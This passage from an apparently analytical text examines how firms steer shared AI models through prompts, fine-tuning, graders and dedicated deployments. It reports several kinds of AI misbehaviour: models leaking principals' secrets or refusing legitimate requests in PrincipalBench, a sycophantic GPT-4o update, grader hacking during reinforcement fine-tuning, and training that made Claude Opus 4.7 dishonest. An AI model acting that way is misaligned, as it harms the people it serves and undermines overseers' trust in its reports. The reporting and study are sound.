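Both developers admit that their models fall short of these documents. Anthropic warned in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to its ideals. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said the same of its current models and the revised Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Spec. But these tests cover OpenAI's own rules, so they don't tell a firm much about how well the models will follow the firm's instructions.

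*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents PrincipalBench, a benchmark that comes closer to a firm's problem. In each test, a model represents a principal and talks to someone whose interests may differ. The principal's briefing contains a task, private facts and limits. For example, a woman selling a used car asks $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and she doesn't want the model to reveal her minimum or her eagerness to sell. The other party, played by a second language model, probes, flatters and invents deadlines. The model can fail by revealing a secret, giving in, or hinting that the seller is in a hurry. It can also fail by refusing a legitimate request, such as the seller asking for a summary of her own notes. An insurer's assistant that negotiated settlements would be in much the same position.

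Li and Shi wrote 75 such tests and used a core of 36 to compare 13 models. Every model took each test three times, once without any instructions about loyalty, once with a seven-rule loyalty prompt, and once with that prompt plus a label on each message identifying the speaker. This gave 108 conversations per model, and Li and Shi repeated the process five times. A program searched the transcripts for the secrets, and two other language models judged whether each conversation had harmed the principal.

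Nine models harmed their principal in fewer than 20 percent of conversations, and three did so in more than half. GLM-4.6 fell in between.

| Model | No loyalty instructions | Loyalty prompt | Loyalty prompt and speaker labels | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 12% | 14% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus | 11% | 19% | 19% | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 19% | 22% | 17% | 19.5% |
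| GLM-4.6 | 43% | 61% | 43% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44% | 76% | 65% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 71% | 71% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 79% | 59% | 75.3% |

The first three columns of percentages come from a single run, so small differences in them mean little. Some differences are large, though, and in opposite directions. The same seven rules halved the harm rate of Qwen3-32B and raised that of GPT-5-mini from 44 to 76 percent. Across the nine better models, the prompt made no significant difference overall. Li and Shi credit it with holding Claude Sonnet to 19.4 percent, but that figure covers all three conditions, and the model scored 19 percent without any loyalty instructions.

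The three weakest models leaked secrets in only 3 percent of conversations but refused legitimate requests in 67 percent, while the nine better models leaked in 12 percent and wrongly refused in 14 percent. The loyalty prompt tells a model to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger, which made a suspicious model more suspicious. In 12 tests designed to make the model mistakenly refuse its own principal, it did so nine times with the prompt alone and three times when the speaker labels were added.

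The gap between the groups remained on 24 new tests that Li and Shi wrote after they finished developing their methods. The better models now leaked more often than they wrongly refused (18 percent versus 9 percent).

These results show that a firm can't rely on a good prompt to work equally well on every model, even within one product line, since Qwen3-32B is in the better group and Qwen3.5-27B is in the worse. The exact rates are less reliable. The main judge was GPT-5-mini, itself one of the models under test. Li and Shi report that three judges agreed perfectly, but only on 60 conversations chosen because the verdict was clear. They didn't test ordinary conversations between a model and one user for comparison, so they can't tell whether GPT-5 refuses more when a third party is involved or is simply cautious. Language models also played the people applying the pressure, and Li and Shi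 expect humans to be harder to resist. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an assistant that handles phone disputes. OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5.

Training did not remove the conflict between leaking and refusing either. Li and Shi trained a much smaller model on the outputs of a prompted Qwen3-32B, so that it would be loyal without the prompt. Failures fell from about 48 to 39 per 108 conversations according to the main judge, but only from 43 to 41 according to the second. Repeating the training reduced one kind of failure and increased another. Li and Shi conclude that no method they tried keeps both kinds of failure low, though they could train only open-weight models.

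Li and Shi also discuss an earlier benchmark, MAGPIE, in which several cooperating agents leaked a lot of private information despite explicit instructions to protect it. Most tests of whether models obey the higher-ranked instruction don't penalize refusals, so a model that refused every request would get full marks.

### Several objectives that steer one model

Rankings like those in the Model Spec are one way to settle a conflict between principals. Chen and colleagues use bidding instead. The players in their game are objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and they bid on every token the model writes. Each objective has a value for every candidate token and can offer a bonus of anything from zero up to that value. Its payoff is the expected value of the token the model chooses, minus the expected bonus.

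Chen and colleagues prove that the game has a single equilibrium outcome, in which the pull of the base model becomes stronger as the number of objectives grows. A small case shows why. Suppose the base model gives two tokens equal chances. All the objectives want the first token, which is worth $5\tau$ to them in total, where $\tau$ is again the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model. An objective that values the token at $v$ raises its bonus $b$ until $v-b=\tau/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of that token. The total bonus needed to reach $p$ is $\tau\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so adding up the conditions for $J$ equal objectives gives

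$$5 = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{J}{1-p}.$$

A single objective with the whole value raises the probability of the token from 50 to about 75 percent. Two objectives with half the value each raise it to only 57 percent. With three, a bonus would be a net loss for each objective, so no bonus is added and the probability stays at 50 percent.

Each objective pays its whole bonus but gets only part of the benefit, like the insurers who shared a lobbyist. In the lobbyist formula, this loss vanished when the agent was indifferent to risk, because the insurers could recover their payments through the fixed fee. Chen and colleagues allow neither a fixed fee nor a negative bonus, so the loss remains even though their model has no risk aversion. The conclusion that sharing a language model causes no dilution therefore depends on how its principals influence it. If the principals are ranked, they don't bid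 against each other and this kind of dilution doesn't occur, but the lower-ranked principal gets nothing in a conflict.

The bidding worked well as an engineering method. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and steered Alpaca-7B, a small open model, under different weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored each method by the area under the best combinations it reached. Bidding scored 261, and the best of three alternatives scored 114. Bidding also let small scoring models steer a version of Alpaca about nine times as large (356 against 262). When they added humor as a third objective, using a different base model, the advantage almost disappeared (7.26 against 7.17). Since the scoring models define what counts as a good answer, any flaw in them carries over into the result. A customer firm couldn't run this method through a system prompt,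 because it has to read and change the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step.

### Updates behind an unchanged prompt

A firm's assistant can start behaving differently even if the firm never changes its prompt, because the developer can replace the model behind it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was supposed to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The updated model was sycophantic, agreeing too readily with users, and OpenAI withdrew the update on April 29.

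Li and Shi attribute sycophancy to training on human ratings, which teaches a model to defer to the current speaker. In a chat with one user, this deference makes the answers less truthful. When a firm uses the model to handle claims calls, the current speaker is the caller, so a sycophantic assistant might also be too quick to accept the caller's account of who caused an accident.

The April update went to ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product. Customer firms use the models through a programming interface (API), where they choose a model by name, and their exposure depended on that choice. In March 2025, OpenAI had released an update in ChatGPT and, at the same time, in the API under the name chatgpt-4o-latest. It planned to bring the improvements some weeks later to a dated model, which is a fixed version that firms can keep using (pin). OpenAI mentioned no change to any API model in its notes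 on the April update, so firms that had pinned a dated version almost certainly did not get the update. Firms that used chatgpt-4o-latest, which follows ChatGPT, may have had the sycophantic model for up to four days, but it is unclear from the notes whether they did.

OpenAI sometimes updates its products on different schedules. In August 2026 it gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol but kept ChatGPT Work and its coding tool, Codex, on the July version (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). But its changes to the style of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and of GPT-5.5 Instant in May applied to ChatGPT and the API together. Pinning a model version can expose a firm to a bad one. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a new version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring tools detected more flagged content.

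A new version of a model can be worse for a particular firm even when the developer has good reasons for the change. Li and Shi describe an example from Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. It left the training out of Opus 4.8, which was more honest but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The change would have hurt a firm that used Claude to bargain with suppliers and helped one that used it to answer customers' questions, but neither firm had a say in it.

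Test results can also depend on the host. Li and Shi excluded GPT-5-nano from their comparison because its scores on the same tests differed by more than 70 percentage points between direct access through OpenAI and access through OpenRouter, an intermediary.

### The three questions for a system prompt

With a system prompt, the firm sets the performance measure but has to apply it by hand. The model gets no reward for completing a filing and doesn't learn from it. The measure affects the model's behavior only when somebody at Travelers edits the prompt, so its incentive power depends on how often the company tests new wording and how reliably the developer has trained the model to obey.

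This measure can change anything the model can already do and the developer's rules allow, such as its tone, the order of its questions, when it uses a tool and what it keeps confidential. The developer's defaults cover whatever the prompt leaves out. If Travelers wrote nothing about callers who would rather speak to a person, the assistant would treat them according to a default. The company might then find that filings rise when the prompt tells the assistant to keep callers on the line until the form is complete. That instruction would override the default, and the higher filing count would not show that anything had been lost. A firm that scored its assistant only on leaks would have a similar problem, because an assistant that refused to talk would get the best score.

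State Farm and Travelers would still share the model's weights, the developer's rules and possibly the date of the next update. Their prompts would be separate but easy to copy. If State Farm obtained Travelers' prompt and ran it on the same model with similar tools, it would have nearly the same assistant.

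## Fine-tuning on the developer's platform

A fine-tuned model is harder for a rival to copy than a system prompt, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which stay on the developer's servers. The customer firm calls its tuned model by name through the API.

Firms can steer this training with example answers, with pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, or with a program that scores the model's answers. The scoring program is very close to an incentive contract. It is also the first of the three methods that OpenAI's customers have lost.

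### Example answers and ranked pairs

In supervised fine-tuning the firm supplies $N$ prompts $x_i$ and a good answer $y_i$ to each, which people have often written, as OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* notes. Training starts from the weights of the shared base and adjusts them to maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes exactly the answer $y$. Because of the logarithm, raising an answer's probability from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as raising it from 50 to 100 percent. The training therefore changes the model most where the firm's answers differ from what the base would have written.

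An insurer might supply 500 transcripts of calls taken by its best claims handlers. The model would learn the order of their questions and their patience with shaken drivers, along with any habit of hurrying past the deductible. Its performance is measured by how closely it resembles the handlers, not by how many filings it completes. This lets the insurer pass on the handlers' patience without having to define or score it.

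Preference tuning uses pairs. For each prompt the firm supplies an answer $y^+$ that it prefers to another answer $y^-$. Developers use the same kind of comparison in post-training to fit a reward model. OpenAI offers its customers a shortcut called direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. The trick is to read Chen and colleagues' formula backwards, applied to whole answers. If a model trained on a reward $r$ multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales, then the reward must have been $\tau\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$ plus a constant. The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, and the training can maximize

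$$\sum_i \log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+\mid x_i)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

Suppose an insurer's reviewers prefer the first of two answers in 80 percent of comparisons. Training settles where $\sigma$ equals 0.8. At $\tau=1$, the tuned model's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second are then four times the base model's, and at $\tau=0.1$ they are about a million times the base model's. A low $\tau$ gives the firm's preferences more influence over the tuned model, while a high $\tau$ keeps it close to the base.

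### Low-rank adapters

A developer could store a complete new set of weights for every customer, but this would be expensive. A common shortcut leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the tuned model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. With a $W$ of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and a rank of 16 (the width of $B$ and the height of $A$), the addition has 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. That is less than 1 percent. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning through its cloud, describes the method as approximating a large matrix with a lower-rank one, and gives speed and price as the benefits. Strictly, only the change to the matrix has a low rank.

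The pair $B$ and $A$ is called an adapter. A host can keep one copy of $W$ in memory and add each customer's adapter when that customer's calls arrive, so Travelers and State Farm could run on the same chips with separate adapters. Training one adapter would not change the other, so adapters keep two firms' training from interfering and cost far less than a second full copy of $W$.

Adapters also limit what the firm gets. With a rank of 16, the change to a matrix can respond to only 16 independent features of its input. Everything else passes through the shared $W$ as before, so much of the base is likely to remain. An adapter also works only with the base it was trained on, because training fitted it to that particular $W$.

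### A grader for an insurance claim

Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the example answers with a score. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a loop in which the platform draws several answers to each prompt, runs the firm's grader on every one, and updates the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective is the expected score,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[G(x,y)\big],$$

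and in the standard form of such an update each sampled answer moves the weights in the direction

$$\big(G(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $b$ is the average score of the answers to that prompt. An answer that beats the average becomes more likely, in proportion to how far it beats it.

According to OpenAI's *Graders*, a grader returns a number from 0 to 1. It can check whether two strings match, measure how similar two texts are, run the firm's own Python code, or have another language model assign a score. The firm can combine several graders with a formula.

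Take a driver who has hit a deer. The repair costs $3,200 and the deductible is $500. The insurer's senior adjusters decided that the policy covers the damage and that the driver should get $2,700. The model has to return a decision (covered, not covered or needs review), an amount and a short reason. The insurer could write

$$G = 0.5\cdot\text{decision}+0.25\cdot\text{amount}+0.25\cdot\text{reason}.$$

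The first term is 1 if the decision matches the adjusters' and 0 otherwise. A few lines of Python compute the second, which starts at 1 and drops by 0.1 for every $100 of error, to a minimum of 0. Another language model scores the third by comparing the stated reason with the adjusters'. OpenAI's worked example, in which a model answers questions about a company's security, gives half the weight to the verdict and half to the explanation. Suppose the model produces four answers.

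| Answer | Decision | Amount | Reason | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, $2,700, right reason | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | +0.500 |
| Covered, $3,200, right reason, deductible forgotten | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | +0.375 |
| Not covered, $0, fluent but wrong reason | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| Needs review, passed to an adjuster | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.500 |

At first the training makes the second answer more likely, even though it overpays by $500. The average rises above 0.875 only when the model gives the first answer most of the time, and from then on the training discourages the overpayment. OpenAI recommends smooth scores over pass-or-fail ones because partial credit lets the training improve the model before it gets anything completely right.

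The last two rows point to a mistake in the grader. Passing the claim to a person scores less than wrongly refusing it, because the grading model gave half marks to a fluent explanation. A model trained on this formula would learn to decide every claim. The insurer could repair it by adding a check that equals 1 when the answer is "needs review":

$$G=\max\big(0.5\cdot\text{decision}+0.25\cdot\text{amount}+0.25\cdot\text{reason},\;\; 0.65\cdot\text{review}\big).$$

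If the model decides some kind of claim correctly with probability $q$, and a wrong decision scores 0.125, deciding scores $q+0.125(1-q)$ on average. This exceeds 0.65, the score for handing the claim over, only when $q$ is above 0.6, so training favors handing over any kind of claim that the model gets right less than 60 percent of the time. An insurer that wanted a threshold of 80 percent would set the score for handing over to 0.825.

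This method suits only some tasks. OpenAI advises firms to check that experts working independently reach the same answer, and that a lucky guess can't earn a high score. The base model must also succeed some of the time already, or the platform has nothing to reinforce. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, and caps a training file at 50,000.

### Why a grader resembles a pay contract

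A system prompt gives the model instructions but no reward for following them. Examples give it answers to imitate, and ranked pairs show which of two answers is better without scoring either one. With a grader, the firm decides in advance how much reward each outcome earns, as an insurer does in a commission schedule. In the formula for the deer claim, a correct decision earns 0.5 and each $100 of error subtracts 0.025. These weights are the incentive rates. If the insurer moved weight from the reason to the amount, the training would push harder on arithmetic and less on explanation.

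Like the principal in the model of pay and effort, the grader in this example scores the outcome and ignores how the AI model reached it. Noise does harm here too, although an AI model is not risk-averse. OpenAI warns that when lucky guesses earn rewards, the model can learn faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right answer.

Unlike a commission, which rewards a salesman for every sale, the grader only shapes the model's behavior during training. The tuned model then handles every call with the weights fixed at the end of training. The grader also affects which versions are kept, since OpenAI saves a copy at each validation step and keeps the three with the highest average scores.

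The grader also has to score immediately. OpenAI gives a Python grader two minutes and no network access, so it can't wait a month to find out whether the driver disputes the payment. Travelers couldn't train on its rate of completed filings either. It could only have a grading model judge from a transcript whether the caller would probably have finished. The grader can therefore measure only a proxy for the firm's goal, much as premiums sold are only a proxy for good insurance.

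Models in training sometimes exploit this gap, which OpenAI calls grader hacking. If the grading model gave higher scores to reasons that quote many clauses of the policy, the tuned model would learn to quote clauses whether or not they helped the driver. OpenAI's test for this is to have experts mark the same answers, because a model that has hacked its grader gets high scores from the grader and low scores from the experts. The formula for the deer claim has no term for whether the driver understood the decision, so the driver's understanding could get worse during training without lowering the score.

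### What the developer keeps in its own hands

The firm writes the grader, but the developer limits the choice of models. OpenAI has offered reinforcement fine-tuning on only one model, o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025. A firm that wants a language model as judge has to pick from nine OpenAI models, so part of its performance measure is another OpenAI model's score.

OpenAI automatically screens the training data before a job can begin. After training, it tests the new model in 13 categories, including harassment, instructions for illicit acts, sensitive data and advice that breaks its policies. OpenAI sets a pass mark for each category and blocks the model if too many answers fail. One category covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, so an insurer whose calls often involve car accidents might have some trouble passing, depending on the pass mark. If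 a model fails, OpenAI refers the firm to the Model Spec, whose rules also take priority over the firm's prompts.

Microsoft's cloud, which resells OpenAI's models, worked in a similar way in 2025. If the training data contained harmful content above a set severity, the job failed. Microsoft then told the firm the type of harm and did not charge it. Microsoft also tested finished models for harmful answers before letting firms deploy them.

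The developer can enforce these limits without offering stronger incentives than the firm, because it can refuse to start the training or release the result. Within those limits, no other customer's incentives compete with the firm's grader, and in this respect the tuned model is much closer to exclusive agency than a prompted one. But the developer also decides how long the model stays available.

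### OpenAI's withdrawal and the services that remain

OpenAI's 2025 guidance for companies recommended fine-tuning, comparing it to a tailored suit rather than a store-bought one. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI began to close its self-serve fine-tuning service. It told customers that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting has become cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses require tuning (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

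The closure has come in steps, and OpenAI's separate schedule for retiring old models has superseded some of them. The April notice in the table comes from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, and the later dates come from the current version of it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 22, 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will retire o4-mini, along with tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, on October 23 |
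| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start new jobs |
| October 14, 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start new jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, and their tuned versions with them |

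In its May notice, OpenAI promised that tuned models would run until it retired their base models, but for many firms that will be a short time. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but its October 14 notice gave three. A firm that tuned GPT-4.1 on the last possible day could use the tuned model for about a week. Reinforcement fine-tuning appears to have ended already. OpenAI's guide names o4-mini as the only model that supports it, and o4-mini has dropped off the list of upcoming retirements since its October retirement date passed.

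OpenAI recommends replacing tuned GPT-4.1 nano with an untuned GPT-5.4 nano, and according to Sawers the company will add no new models to the tuning platform during the wind-down. A firm that follows the recommendation goes back to writing prompts. Some firms will lose little, if OpenAI is right about its newer models. A firm that tuned a very small model for quick answers has less reason to be satisfied, since a larger model that follows instructions better may also be slower. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running.

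OpenAI's explanation is plausible but also convenient for OpenAI, which has to keep an old base model running for every tuned model. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, thinks that tuning works but takes too much money and time and carries too much risk, for both vendors and users, compared with good prompts and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, thinks that a few companies, such as the makers of coding assistants, train more than ever, while everyone else now adjusts the software around the model. All three have some interest in the outcome, and Sawers writes for Tessl, whose products serve companies that adjust the software around the model.

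Other companies still sold fine-tuning in 2026. Sawers reported in May that companies could tune Google's Gemini models through Google's Vertex AI cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, but he did not say which versions. In the same month, Microsoft offered grader-based tuning of o4-mini to its customers generally and of GPT-5 to a few in a private preview, according to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. A company could therefore tune an OpenAI model through Microsoft that it could not tune on OpenAI's own platform. Firms with the staff for it can also tune open-weight models.

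A firm that switches platforms can take its examples and graders with it, and these may be worth more than the weights it leaves behind. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers, was tuned on about 30,000 legal questions that lawyers, other specialists and engineers spent six months refining. Those questions could be used to tune another base model, but the adapter or weights trained on them would not carry over.

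### Who pays for a better base

A firm that fine-tunes on the platform starts from a base model that the developer paid for. In *Fine-Tuning Games*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) ask how much the developer will invest in that base when its income depends on the revenue customers earn from their tuned versions. In their game, the developer and each customer $i$ first agree on the share $\delta_i$ of that customer's revenue that the developer will receive. The developer then builds a base of quality $a_0$, and finally each customer tunes its own version up to a quality $a_i$.

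Let revenue equal quality, let the base cost $c_0a_0^2$, and let each customer's tuning cost $c_1(a_i-a_0)^2$. The solution starts from the last stage. The customer keeps $1-\delta_i$ of each unit of quality, so it tunes until the next unit costs that much:

$$a_i = a_0+\frac{1-\delta_i}{2c_1}.$$

The gain from tuning doesn't depend on $a_0$, so one more unit of base quality brings one more unit of revenue from every customer. The developer collects $\sum_i\delta_i$ of it and pays $2c_0a_0$, and stops where the two are equal:

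$$a_0=\frac{\sum_i\delta_i}{2c_0}.$$

The share of revenue that each customer gives up improves the base for all of them. A customer that gives up another 10 percent of its revenue therefore pays for the whole improvement but gets only part of the benefit. The table shows payoffs, meaning revenue minus costs, for ten insurers with $c_0=c_1=1$.

| Arrangement | Base quality | Insurer that may stop paying | Each of the other nine | Developer | Everyone together |
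|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give 40 percent | 2.0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 5.20 | 18.10 |
| One gives nothing, nine give 40 percent | 1.8 | 2.05 | 1.17 | 4.32 | 16.90 |
| Nobody gives anything | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.50 |

The insurer that stops paying gains 0.76, while the others and the developer together lose 1.96. Every insurer has the same incentive, so if each could set its own share and still use the base, they would end up in the third row. But if the ten had to agree on a single share, they would choose to give about 47 percent, because a better base is worth that much to each of them.

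Laufer and colleagues show that whether a customer gains by paying the developer less depends on costs. With these cost functions, a customer does best to pay nothing if tuning costs it no more than the base costs the developer ($c_1\le c_0$), or if the other customers' shares already add up to at least $1-c_0/c_1$. An insurer that tunes at twice the developer's cost and is the only customer does best to give the developer a third of its revenue, because the developer then does more of the work at a lower cost. If two other customers each give 25 percent of their revenue, the insurer does best to give nothing.

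By the same logic, a developer that can dictate the terms can do better by leaving some revenue to its customer. If it has a single customer that tunes at half the developer's cost, it does best to take two thirds of the revenue. This gives it a payoff of 0.33 (with $c_0=1$), compared with 0.25 if it took everything, because the customer would then do no tuning.

No one in the fine-tuning game is risk-averse, so risk aversion can't explain the free-riding. As in Chen and colleagues' bidding among objectives, there is no fixed fee, so the payment that motivates the agent is also the full price the customer pays.

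Developers usually charge a fee for tuning and a fee for use, as *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* describes, rather than a share of revenue. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), which builds on the same game, treats the share as a stand-in for licences and subscriptions. A published price per token has part of the effect of an agreement among the ten insurers, because a small customer has to pay it or go without the model. A large insurer that negotiates a discount is closer to the second row of the table, because it saves the full discount and bears only a small part of the damage to the base.

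The game also simplifies by treating quality as a single number, so an insurer that wants patience and a retailer that wants speed would both be content with a higher $a_0$. It implies that a better base never reduces tuning, which contradicts the reason OpenAI gave for ending the service. Laufer and colleagues' general version can account for that reason because it lets the cost of tuning depend on the quality of the base. They sort customers into contributors, who improve the model, free-riders, who sell it as it is, and abstainers, who don't use it. (A free-rider in this sense may be paying its full share.) A customer uses the base if its part of the revenue from the untuned model covers its fixed costs, and it tunes if the first small improvement earns more than it costs. If newer models leave less to improve, tuning may stop being worthwhile for some contributors, who then become free-riders.

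A customer in that position affects the quality of its model only through what it pays. In the table, each insurer that gives 40 percent contributes 0.2 of the total base of 2.0, or a tenth. With a thousand equal customers, each would contribute a thousandth.

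## Dedicated deployments and negotiated exceptions

A customer that supplies a thousandth of a developer's income gets the base model more or less unchanged. Bigger customers can negotiate, and developers sell them several different arrangements under the name "dedicated". Most change where a model runs, who can see its work and when a new version replaces it. Only a few change what the model will do, and the US government has spent much of 2026 in a dispute with one developer over how far those changes should go.

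### Kinds of dedicated deployment

With reserved capacity, the host sets aside chips for a single customer. This affects how quickly the model answers, but not how it answers. Suppose Travelers and State Farm each send 450 requests a minute to shared machines that can handle 1,000. If requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average response takes 1/(capacity − load) minutes, or 0.6 seconds. If a hailstorm pushes State Farm's traffic up to 530, Travelers' callers also wait 3 seconds. If Travelers reserved half the machines, its callers would wait 1.2 seconds regardless of State Farm's traffic. Reserving capacity protects a firm from other customers' traffic spikes, but it makes responses slower on ordinary days because the firm can't use other customers' idle machines.

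In a private installation, the model runs in a computing environment that serves only one customer. The best-documented case is Claude Gov, a line of models Anthropic makes for national security users, because a lawsuit made details of how it works public. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used it since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Department or to a main contractor, it can't read the Department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

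A frozen version does not change after the customer receives it. Deployed Claude models do not change on their own, and Anthropic can replace one only by training a new model. Before the Department starts using a new model, it and its cloud providers test the model on prompts that resemble real work. They can reject it, and Anthropic responds to their feedback and requests but still does the training itself.

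Reserved capacity, private installations and frozen versions do not change the model's performance measure. The model still gives each answer the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the weights $\theta$ still come from training that the developer designed and scored. The buyer has chosen the machines, who may read $x$, and when $\theta$ changes. An assistant that agrees too readily with callers would do the same on a private server, and freezing it would preserve the fault. Hosting can accidentally change a model's scores, as Li and Shi found with GPT-5-nano, but that gives the buyer no control over them.

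A buyer gets different behavior on purpose only if the developer changes the rules or the weights.

| What the buyer gets | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity | Speed when other customers are busy | Weights, rules and access to data |
| Private installation | Who can see the requests and switch the model off | Weights |
| Frozen version | The date of the next update | The training behind the version |
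| Different rules | Which uses the contract or the safeguards allow | Often the weights |
| Different weights | The model's own tendencies | Usually the pretraining |

### One model behind two sets of safeguards

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its extra safeguards block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can protect or harm people. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only through its trusted access programs, with safeguards designed to support work in those fields, according to the announcement quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. tbreak reports that only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch.

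Anthropic had split the previous generation the same way in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when a user asked Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), the system passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* reports that Anthropic described the restrictions as a layer applied while the model runs, separate from the weights.

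The value of such an exception depends on how often the filter flags a buyer's requests, because the weaker model answers those and the stronger one answers the rest. The filter should flag almost none of the requests from an insurer's claims assistant, so access to Mythos 5 would have gained the insurer almost nothing. It could flag many from a company that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses, which would make the exception worth a great deal. The same weights would answer both firms' unflagged requests.

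OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra along similar lines. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. The model itself went on general release, starting with organizations in the Daybreak Access program, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

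Both developers present these limits as safety measures and grant access based on who the buyer is and what work they do. An insurer presumably couldn't get the full cyber features for its claims assistant by offering to pay double. But OpenAI also sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI went further with an earlier model by changing its weights. It fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber for defensive security work and offered it to thousands of developers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. That moved the performance measure toward what defenders need, but OpenAI designed the training and everyone in the program shared the resulting model. A bank's security team therefore got a more suitable common agent, but not its own.

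### Claude Gov and the demand for all lawful uses

Claude Gov combines a private, frozen installation with looser rules. Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to follow human values and intentions, running safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and holding customers to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitoring safeguard can't intervene and only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Department's platforms also allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

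Two prohibitions remained throughout, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Department used the model.

An agency could get some limits changed just by reporting a problem. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government until the CDC could use the model for its work.

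In fall 2025, while planning to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the Department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Department contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave practical reasons for refusing, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not foresee what AI makes possible in surveillance. The company also said that giving up the limits would defeat its founders' purpose in creating it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

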